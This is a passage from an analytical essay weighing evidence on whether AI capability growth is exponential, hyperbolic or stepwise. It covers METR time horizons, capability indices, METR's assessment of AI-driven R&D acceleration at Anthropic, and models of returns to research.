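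#### Reliability relative to people

People fail at long tasks too. In the 2025 study, professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the two harder sets of tasks. Some therefore argue for measuring an AI system's reliability relative to that of people. By that measure, the horizon can become infinite without any unusual change in the AI.

To see how, suppose that both people and AI follow METR's curve with a β of 1. Let H be the 50% horizon of people and h that of the AI system. Define the relative horizon as the length at which the AI succeeds half as often as people do. A little algebra gives:

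relative horizon = hH / (H − 2h)

If H is 100 hours, an AI system with an ordinary horizon of 10 hours has a relative horizon of 12.5 hours. The relative horizon is 50 hours when the ordinary horizon is 25 hours, 200 hours when it is 40 hours, and infinite when it is 50 hours, which is only one doubling from 25.

So steady exponential growth on METR's scale becomes a finite-time singularity on the relative scale, even though performance on every task is the same. The infinite value means only that the AI system is at least half as reliable as people on tasks of every length. This could matter a great deal for jobs, but it's weak evidence of accelerating capability. It's hard to choose between the two scales on principle because, as Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability*, no measure of AI capability has units that always represent the same amount of improvement.

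### Hyperbola, single step or noise

The September 2026 release of GPT-6 Astra makes it possible to test these curves against data from after they were published. Each forecast in the table starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes in February 2025.

| Growth after February 2025 | 50% horizon in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Doubling every 212 days (the trend since 2019) | 6 hours |
| Doubling every 104 days (the trend in 2024) | 43 hours |
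| First doubling in 104 days, each later one 10% shorter | 178 hours |
| First doubling in 104 days, each later one 15% shorter | 1,440 hours |
| Measured for GPT-6 Astra | about 40 hours |

The fast exponential was almost exactly right, though METR had warned against extrapolating it. The slow one was too low by a factor of more than six. If each doubling had taken 15% less time than the last, the horizon would have reached almost nine months of full-time work, which is far outside any reasonable error. The 10% version is too high by a factor of 4.5, but it is harder to dismiss because the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times METR's central estimate.

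On its own, the change in the growth rate around 2024 looks like feedback. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, puts growth in task length at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year since. If each rate is taken as the rate at the middle of its period, the implied exponent is 1.15, the same as when each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and the implied singularity is around the end of 2027.

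According to that hyperbola, the horizon should have doubled about every 124 days on average between November 2023 and April 2025, and about every 70 days between April 2025 and September 2026. On Time Horizon 1.1, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.6 minutes, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had one of 121 minutes. With a horizon of 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra, the doubling times are 104 days in the first period and 120 in the second, so growth did not speed up.

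The estimate for o3 affects both periods, and its confidence interval runs from 74 to 201 minutes. Using 74 minutes gives a doubling time of 121 days in the first period and 103 in the second, a slight acceleration but much less than the hyperbola requires. The change of test between o3 and GPT-6 Astra is a bigger source of uncertainty. If the new tasks are harder for AI than old tasks that take humans the same time, growth since April 2025 has been faster than estimated here.

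A single change of slope in 2024 therefore fits best, and the likely cause is the arrival of reasoning models. Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability sped up at about the time the first of these models appeared. They work through a problem in steps before answering, and developers train them to do this largely with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, so Epoch AI suspects that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

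*METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. The reasoning is that developers can increase spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it is a small share of the total, but afterwards it can grow only as fast as the total. This slowdown had not happened by November 2026. A doubling every 3.6 months is tenfold growth a year, the same rate as in the post. The data do not rule out another increase in the growth rate, or a decrease.

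### S-curves fitted to the same data

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) fitted a single S-curve to METR's original estimates for 15 leading models. The fit placed the inflection point, where growth in hours per year is fastest, on 6 June 2025. METR's own attempt to fit an S-curve had put it far in the future.

A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. On the original tasks, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and xAI's Grok 4 a horizon of 109 minutes in July, so the implied ceiling is roughly three and a half hours. The data for the fit ended in November 2025. A month later, METR reported 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tasks, which is above the ceiling, although the interval is wide. Even the lower limit for Claude Opus 4.6, five hours, is above it, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon is more than ten times as long.

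The S-curve has a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential, but the paper acknowledges that this comparison is unfair because only the S-curve minimises errors in raw minutes. The forum post that fitted a hyperbola to METR's data has the same flaw. A typical error of five minutes is small for a model with a three-hour horizon but longer than the entire horizon of a model with a four-minute horizon. A fit in minutes therefore depends almost entirely on the last few models, and the first four years of growth barely affect it.

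The paper's main model multiplies two S-curves, one for a language model's basic abilities and one for reasoning. The fitted inflection points are in November 2024 and June 2026. The model's forecast stays close to METR's exponential, which doubles every seven months, until about July 2026 and then flattens. Both forecasts were much too low. Even the exponential, starting from GPT-5's 138 minutes on the original tasks, reaches less than nine hours by September 2026.

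Their failure does not refute the idea behind the model. When technologies multiply each other's effects, their combined effect can keep growing even as each one levels off, as long as new ones keep arriving. In a simplified version where all the technologies improve at the same pace, the combined growth rate drops each time one levels off, and growth stops when the last one does. The paper's stated aim was to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to provide a rigorous forecast.

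METR replies to such proposals that it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and that small differences in the early data can produce very different ceilings. The two inflection points illustrate the second claim, since one is far in the future and the other has already passed.

### Success on real research tasks

Most real work is messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. Kwa and colleagues scored their harder tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as unclear feedback or the need to coordinate with others in real time. Each extra point lowered success by about eight percentage points for tasks of the same length. These tasks averaged 3.2, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Success had improved about as fast on the messier half of the tasks as on the rest, so messiness seemed to lower the trend without changing its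 slope.

In 2026, AI developers began to publish data on their own research work. The September edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) used an AI classifier to examine what researchers asked coding agents to do, judge whether the agents succeeded, and estimate how long a person would have taken. Success rates generally rose from January to July. People still had to steer the agents at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

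The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents completed tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

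METR's formula turns these percentages into rough time horizons. The table places each group of tasks at the middle of its range on a log scale and extends the curve to other success rates.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.6 hours | 5.7 hours | 3.8 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

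Two groups of tasks are weak evidence for a whole curve, especially at 80%, which lies far outside both. Even so, the pattern at OpenAI differs markedly from the one on METR's original tasks, where the 50% and 80% horizons grew at the same pace. At OpenAI, success on hard tasks rose quickly while the 80% horizon barely moved, because the success curve became flatter.

Tasks that nobody could complete as described might explain part of this. If 15% of requests are too ambiguous to satisfy or depend on broken tools, an agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, but only on 59% to reach 50%. The 80% horizon would then grow slowly even if the agents were improving fast. OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan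 casi la* (2026).

#### Naam's critique

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the writer Ramez Naam used the company data to argue that benchmark trends badly mislead people about real work. He estimates that the horizon at 80% success is about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools. Estimates that convert scores on a general capability index into METR's horizons are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times the Google figure. The original *AI 2027* curve, which he says had AI completing tasks several months long by late 2026, is more than 100 times too high.

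Part of the gap comes from a difference in units. METR times people who are new to a project. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few real issues from METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the staff who maintained the code. If OpenAI and Google estimate how long their own researchers would need, dividing the gap by 5 to 18 reduces it to roughly two- to eightfold. Naam allows for a difference of up to ten times, which leaves a three- to fourfold gap. At a 3.6-month doubling time, a two- to eightfold gap is a delay of four to eleven months.

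His second claim, that real-world horizons are also growing more slowly, matters more here because a constant gap is compatible with any shape of growth. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. The OpenAI figures above support his finding at 80%. At 50%, the difference is much smaller, with a doubling time of 5 months compared with METR's 3.6, although at those rates the gap between real work and the benchmark would still double about once a year. At 35%, there is hardly any difference.

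So the claim is right about work that researchers want to hand over without checking, but much weaker about work where a failed attempt matters little. Neither version shows growth speeding up, though data from only two dates, seven months apart, could not reveal a change in the growth rate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), whose evidence covers only one period, finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research while people remain involved, with no significant acceleration of the whole process.

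Naam also points out that exponential growth soon closes a large gap. Closing a hundredfold gap takes less than seven doublings, which would take two years at METR's recent pace, less than three years at the pace of OpenAI's 50% horizon, and more than ten years at the pace of its 80% horizon.

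## Capability indices and the speed-up at Anthropic in 2026

A capability index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, so it can keep tracking progress on harder tests after AI systems master the easier ones. The research group Epoch AI publishes the main public index, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has its own version, AECI. In November 2026, METR used AECI to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI. If METR is right, AI has begun to provide the kind of feedback that the second stage of Kendiukhov's model requires.

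### How the index turns benchmarks into one scale

A plain average of benchmark scores would be misleading, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. ECI instead assigns an ability to every model and a difficulty to every benchmark, choosing the values that best reproduce the known scores. It assumes that success follows a logistic curve:

odds of success = e^(α(C − D))

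Here C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how sharply success rises with ability. If every ten points of ability multiply the odds of success by four, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, a model ten points better scores 80%, and one 20 points better scores 94%. Beyond that, models' scores on the benchmark barely differ, and the index has to rely on harder tests. Results from models that have taken both easy and hard benchmarks put those benchmarks on the same scale. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* counts 37 benchmarks in the index.

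Only the difference between C and D affects the predicted scores, so the zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes them by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150.

METR's time-horizon curve has the same form. For a model with time horizon h and a task of length t, the odds of success are (h/t)^β, or e^(β(ln h − ln t)), so ln h corresponds to ability and ln t to difficulty. Adding a fixed number of points to the index should therefore multiply the time horizon by a fixed factor. If ten points double the horizon, a model series that gains ten points a year doubles its horizon every year. A straight line on ECI thus corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon, and a steepening line corresponds to faster-than-exponential growth.

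The match is only approximate, because ECI covers many skills that METR's tasks don't. A single score also leaves out differences between models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* finds that one dimension explains much of the variation in benchmark results, but that a second, weaker one separates Claude models from OpenAI's. The five models highest on this second dimension all came from Anthropic, and the five lowest from OpenAI. The choice of benchmarks can therefore affect how fast one company seems to progress relative to another.

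This matters for AECI, which uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. It includes about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, but few results link the internal tests to the public ones. AECI and ECI scores are not directly comparable.

### The steeper slope since 2024

Epoch AI found that the best score on ECI rose 90% faster after April 2024 than in the two years before. It also found that growth in METR's time horizons sped up by 40% from October 2024. If ECI were exactly a logarithm of the time horizon, the two percentages would be equal. Some of the gap is probably noise, and some may come from the wider range of skills that ECI covers.

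For three of its four measures of capability, Epoch AI found that separate linear trends for reasoning models and other models fit the data better than a smooth curve or any other fit it tried. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, an index built from the WeirdML V2 benchmark, showed no acceleration. Epoch AI warns that the split between reasoning models and other models is not clear-cut, because developers began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer at about the same time.

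The size of the apparent 2024 change depends heavily on a few early scores. In Epoch AI's table of leading models, GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023 and GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6 in April 2024, a gain of 1.4 points in 13 months. By November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had reached 154, a gain of about 26 points in 19 months. But the interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1, so the gain in the first period could have been almost seven points or even negative, which makes the earlier growth rate much harder to measure than the later one.

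### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcounts, staff surveys, records of spending on AI agents, and forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

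Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the terms of METR's work. METR put in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety.

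Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, but thought it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

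#### The estimates

METR compared growth since October 2025 with growth over the previous 18 months. Its estimates vary considerably with the data and method used.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent speed as a multiple of the earlier speed |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2, perhaps nearer 1.3 or 3 |
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
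| Alternative ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, published with Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |

The range of 1.3 to 3 is subjective. METR would not be surprised by a figure near either end, and members of its team disagreed among themselves. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier results may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

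Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that the figure rose from 1.7 to 1.9 because METR added new, unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Models 2, 3 and 4 and says their training runs ended between July and October 2026. On the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Claude Mythos arrived and otherwise unchanged progress, but that the internal models rule this out. Outsiders cannot test the internal models, so they have to trust Anthropic's scores and METR's reading of them.

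If the two scales correspond as described above, a speed of 1.9 on the index means that the time horizon's exponential growth rate has nearly doubled. METR summarises this as two years of progress at the earlier pace in one year. A hyperbola requires the growth rate to keep rising, and the near-doubling does not show that it is still doing so.

#### The cause

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the present speed-up, but calls this figure very uncertain. It thinks other causes played a large part when the speed-up began in late 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* gives hiring, new data and a research breakthrough as examples of causes that could have started the speed-up but would not explain why it has lasted.

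If Anthropic is progressing at 1.9 times its old speed and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old speed without AI. Readers cannot check the 80% figure, because the published version omits most of the reasoning behind it.

Anthropic staff told METR that AI mainly assists researchers and does not yet replace them. AI could not make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers saw early signs that it soon might. In informal Slack polls, employees with access to the best internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treats these estimates as very weak evidence because employees gave them little thought and because individual productivity gains do not speed up the whole company by the same factor.

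METR lists reasons it could be wrong in either direction. AECI focuses on tasks with checkable answers, so it may overstate broader progress, and Bot Mutiny adds that models are close to the maximum score on more and more of Anthropic's benchmarks. But AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's practical effects, and some growth rates appear to have risen again recently. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in that conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work.

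The method also detects an acceleration only after developers have built the better models, as METR had pointed out in July 2026. Separating AI's contribution to the acceleration requires estimates of human research and computing power as well.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

Anthropic may have caught up with a change that OpenAI made earlier. The blogger nostalgebraist separates the public ECI scores by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024. The industry's acceleration in 2024 came from OpenAI, and Anthropic's models did not improve faster at that time. Anthropic's trend steepened in late 2025, by about the same factor of two. Each company therefore sped up once, and the industry as a whole did not become four times as fast. On this account, Anthropic sped up because of large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which it adopted later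 than OpenAI.

This explains the timing well and fits the slower acceleration across all developers. It also fits the time horizons of the leading models, which doubled about as fast before April 2025 as after it. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, eight months before METR's break. The explanation therefore holds only if the large increase in reinforcement learning came well after that release, and outsiders don't have the data to test that.

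An unusually slow period before October 2025 would also make later growth look faster. METR gives this as one reason for caution. If Anthropic's normal speed was 25% higher than its measured speed in the earlier period, the multiple falls from 1.9 to 1.5. Anthropic's safety policy avoids part of this problem, because its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. In August 2026, Anthropic did not think it had reached that threshold. By early November, it had told investors that it might do so imminently.

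#### A larger class of models

Claude Mythos belongs to a larger class of models than the earlier Claude Opus series, and the move to a larger class may have produced a one-off jump. Todd had similarly noted before METR's assessment that one impressive result could come from an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic could not sustain.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart to test the idea. A jump at Mythos followed by growth at 1.63 times the old slope fits the data quite well. If the faster slope starts ten weeks after an early version of Mythos became available, to allow researchers time to learn to use it, the multiple is 1.69. With the Mythos models left out, the remaining Claude models have been improving even faster, by about 35 points a year against 27 to 29 for Mythos. dprkay suspects that they are catching up by learning from Mythos's outputs.

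A jump explains only some of the measured acceleration. dprkay guesses that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times the old rate for much of 2026 and reached twice the old rate only recently. These are fits by eye to a small number of models, with wide error bars, so they are more useful for showing which explanations are possible than for choosing between them.

#### More computing power for experiments

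Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as to train finished models, so METR's finding about training compute does not settle whether more compute for experiments contributed to the speed-up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did. When AI makes researchers more productive, they can try more ideas, and a company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. After accounting for this increase in compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%.

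Tadepalli uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to research labour to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45. If both inputs grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a log scale. Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%, which is in line with Tadepalli's conclusion. But he infers the increase in research compute from Anthropic's incentives, so his figure assumes that the company responds to them sensibly.

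Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* describes objections from other researchers, including David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind. They argued that the redactions left the study without enough empirical support, and that spending on computing power seemed to be driving Anthropic's progress and was growing even faster than capability.

The second objection is incomplete, because fast growth in spending does not by itself explain a change of slope. On an index that rises with the logarithm of computing power, the line gets steeper only if spending grows at a faster rate. The same is true of hiring, which two of the 11 researchers quoted by METR mention as a main cause.

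Even if Tadepalli is right, some of the extra spending is part of the feedback. Anthropic would have bought the computing power because AI made it more useful. But this part of the feedback can keep speeding up only if the supply of money, chips and electricity does too.

### What a doubling requires, and what forecasters made of it

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if it has doubled the speed of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she treats capability as the product of training compute and software efficiency. If only software progress has sped up, software efficiency must be improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall rate. Allowing for uncertainty, she uses a range of two to three times.

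Software progress in turn depends on labour and on computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour has increased, labour must have grown by the square of the gain in software progress, or four- to ninefold. Because new ideas also get harder to find, Cotra raises her estimate to about tenfold. She notes that this is close to the 12-fold gain Anthropic's staff reported.

METR puts little trust in those self-reports, which makes the agreement less reassuring. Suppose the true gain in labour is threefold, and software and training compute each supply half of normal progress. Software then improves 1.7 times as fast as normal, and overall progress is only about 1.4 times as fast. If research compute has also tripled relative to its old trend, software improves three times as fast and overall progress doubles. The research compute that Tadepalli adds could therefore explain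 METR's result even if the effect on researchers is much smaller.

Cotra concluded that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside forecasters had expected. On 10 November 2026, four days after her post, the AI Futures Project published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a great deal. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast had thought there was only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company.

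In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam includes the project's recent updates in his criticism of benchmark trends. That criticism has some force here because AECI also measures checkable tasks. But METR also had internal data and interviews, which are harder to dismiss as an artefact of benchmarks.

### A hyperbola or one step up

METR's result is easy to turn into a singularity date. Suppose that the growth rate of the time horizon doubles while the horizon itself rises 16-fold. The implied exponent is:

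n = 1 + ln(2) / ln(16) = 1.25

If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows at a continuous rate of 2.08 a year, so the singularity is 1/(0.25 × 2.08) = 1.9 years away. The table gives the result for other values in METR's range, with the same 16-fold rise and present growth rate.

| Growth rate now as a multiple of the old rate | Implied exponent | Years to singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.09 | 5.1 |
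| 1.4 | 1.12 | 4.0 |
| 1.9 | 1.23 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 1.40 | 1.2 |

The 16-fold rise is also an assumption. If the doubling time was eight months until October 2025 and four months afterwards, the horizon rose only about 6.4-fold between the midpoints of METR's earlier and later periods, which gives an exponent of 1.37 and a singularity 1.3 years away.

These dates also depend on the assumption that all of the acceleration is feedback from AI. If AI caused only 80% of an increase in the growth rate from 1 to 1.9, it raised the rate from about 1.2 to 1.9. With a 16-fold rise in the horizon, the singularity is then 2.8 years away. If AI caused half of the increase, it is about five years away.

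A single step up in the growth rate also fits this evidence. An exponential that switches from the lower average rate to the higher one in October 2025 matches the averages for both periods exactly and has no singularity. METR's chart shows two straight lines, which is consistent with a single step, but a gentle curve through so few points would look much the same.

The two readings can be told apart only when there is a third period to compare. On the hyperbola with an exponent of 1.25, the time horizon grows 3.3-fold in the next six months, compared with 2.8-fold if it keeps doubling every four months. If a year's growth of 29 points on the index corresponds to three doublings, the difference is a little over two points. The 95% interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score was almost seven points wide, so the score of one model released after six months would not show which reading is right. After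 12 months, the time horizon has grown 19-fold on the hyperbola and eightfold on the exponential, a difference of about 12 points, which should be easy to see.

An intermediate possibility is that the line became steeper in 2024, again in late 2025 and again in mid-2026, so that each period looks exponential while the whole series accelerates. dprkay considers this super-exponential growth in practice. The public data do not yet show this pattern for the industry as a whole, because the first two changes in slope occurred at different companies.

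dprkay also suggests that the index may have a bias towards straight lines. Researchers design new benchmarks around what current models can nearly do, and developers train models to do well on the new benchmarks. If so, a straight line partly reflects the habits of the people who build the tests.

### Capability has no natural scale

All these exponents treat the time horizon as the level of AI capability, so Lewis's objection that no measure of capability has equal units applies to them. A metre is the same length everywhere on a ruler, but nobody can show that going from 130 to 140 on an index is as large an improvement as going from 150 to 160. Points on ECI are equal in the narrow sense that each adds the same amount to the logarithm of the odds on a given benchmark. This follows from the model's formula and doesn't make the points equal in difficulty, intelligence or usefulness.

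Unless an index has equal units, the shape of its growth curve is largely a matter of choice. In the table, an index S rises by ten points a year. The other three columns are strictly increasing functions of S, so all four rank AI systems in the same order.

| Year | S | ln(S) | 2^(S/10) | 100/(60 − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.30 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 20 | 3.00 | 4 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 30 | 3.40 | 8 | 3.3 |
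| 3 | 40 | 3.69 | 16 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 50 | 3.91 | 32 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 60 | 4.09 | 64 | infinite |

The index S grows linearly. Its logarithm grows more and more slowly, 2^(S/10) grows exponentially, and the last column is a hyperbola with an exponent of 2 and a singularity in year 5. All the columns describe the same AI systems on different scales. The last column's scale is an odd choice, but the relative time horizon, which compares AI with people, becomes infinite in much the same way.

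Moving the zero point can greatly change the exponent. If an index gains 15 points a year when it stands at 140 and 30 points a year when it stands at 160, the implied exponent is 5.2, with a singularity 1.3 years away. Subtracting 100 from every score changes none of the predicted benchmark results, but the exponent becomes 1.7 and the singularity is 2.8 years away. Adding 100 instead gives an exponent of 8.7 and a singularity 1.1 years away. An exponent calculated directly from ECI or AECI scores is therefore meaningless. The time horizon is better because zero minutes is a real zero, but adding an hour to a one-hour horizon may not represent the same gain in capability as adding an hour to a 40-hour one.

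Comparisons of speed depend on the scale used to measure capability. Suppose a company's best model goes from 125 to 140 on the index in one year and from 140 to 170 in the next. The second year's gain is twice the first on the index. If S is the index score, the second gain is 1.2 times the first on the scale log(S − 100) and almost 11 times the first on the scale 2^(S/10). "Two years of progress in one" is true on AECI, but another reasonable scale could give a different number.

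If the slope of a capability index doubles on a particular day, it also doubles on every smooth scale that preserves the order of the scores, because the change of scale stretches the curve equally just before and just after that day. A suitable change of scale can, however, turn a gradual acceleration into a straight line. So if Anthropic's progress did change abruptly in October 2025, the choice of index did not create the change. The exact ratio of the two slopes is less certain, because METR had to estimate them from models released many months on either side.

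Comparisons at the same level of capability do not depend on the units used to measure capability. If one company reaches every score six months after another, it is six months behind on any scale, and a shrinking gap means it is catching up. This makes nostalgebraist's explanation easier to test than a claim about the growth exponent. The computing power needed to reach a fixed score is also a physical quantity, with a real zero and meaningful ratios.

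The same approach works for AI's effect on research. A researcher can compare how long a team takes to raise a given model's score from 150 to 155 with and without AI's help. The ratio of the two times is the same on every scale, because the improvement is the same in both cases.

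## Whether AI's feedback into AI research is strong enough

AI's feedback into AI research has barely begun, so past growth curves are a poor guide to its strength. Some researchers try to estimate it directly from how much adding researchers speeds up research and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If extra AI researchers speed up progress by more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down, AI software could improve hyperbolically even with a fixed stock of chips.

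### Replacing people with AI researchers

The usual starting point is Charles Jones's equation for the production of ideas, in a slightly more general form than his equation for US productivity:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software, for example how much work it gets out of a given amount of computing power. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each of them is. The other two parameters decide the shape of the curve:

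- λ measures the gain from adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work.
- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of A is δL^λ/A^β, so if β is 1 and the number of researchers stays the same, growth halves each time A doubles. (In the earlier version of the equation, φ was 1 − β.)

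A fixed team of people therefore makes slower and slower progress in percentage terms. AI researchers are different because better software lets the same chips run more of them. If AI can do all the research, the effective number of researchers is the computing power available to run them, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software:

L = CA

Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

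With C fixed, this is the general growth equation with feedback exponent n = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling of A doubles the AI workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but new ideas also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^β. Growth is hyperbolic if λ is above β and slower than exponential if λ is below β.

Ord points out that this models an efficiency explosion, because the AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on raising its own intelligence whenever that would help more.

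#### One case on each side of the line

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work through a case where λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, the averages of estimates from three fields of AI research. The feedback exponent is then 1.39. Each doubling of efficiency raises the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the time software improvements have been taking to halve the computing power needed for training. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start, and the singularity comes after 19.

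A λ of 1.40 is strange, because Jones's model normally caps λ at 1. A higher value means that extra researchers make each other more productive instead of getting in each other's way, or that the data undercount research effort. With λ at 1 and β reduced in the same proportion, the singularity comes after 26 months.

In the opposite case, with λ at 0.83 and β at 1, n is 0.83 and each doubling takes 12.5% longer than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the tenth takes 13 months, and a thousandfold improvement takes almost seven years, compared with about four at a constant pace.

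Even in the second case, automation could speed up research greatly at first. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to run the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million researchers, if expert-level AI costs about as much to run as present systems. The leading companies employ only thousands of researchers. A jump of that size would raise the growth rate once, and the exponent determines whether the growth rate then keeps rising or falls back.

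Both cases also assume that AI does all the research, but it does not yet. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

### Estimates of the returns to research

Most studies estimate the ratio λ/β, called the returns to research effort, or r. This ratio is above 1 exactly when the feedback exponent is above 1, and it is easier to measure. If software improves at a steady rate while the research workforce grows, the extra researchers must be just offsetting the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In that case, r equals the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software quality quadruples while research effort doubles, r is 2.

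Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI used this model in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They counted published papers in three fields as a measure of research effort and compared the counts with existing estimates of how fast each field's software had improved. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses an estimate from computer vision, and Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduces a study that includes computer chess. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares these results with a new estimate based mainly on the computing power needed to run AI.

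The last column of the table assumes that AI does all the research, that β is 1, and that the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Time to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | 10 months |
| Computer vision (Ho and Whitfill) | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | 27 months |
| Computer vision (Forethought) | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | 35 months |
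| Efficiency of AI software (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 8 years |
| Computer chess (Epoch AI) | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | never |

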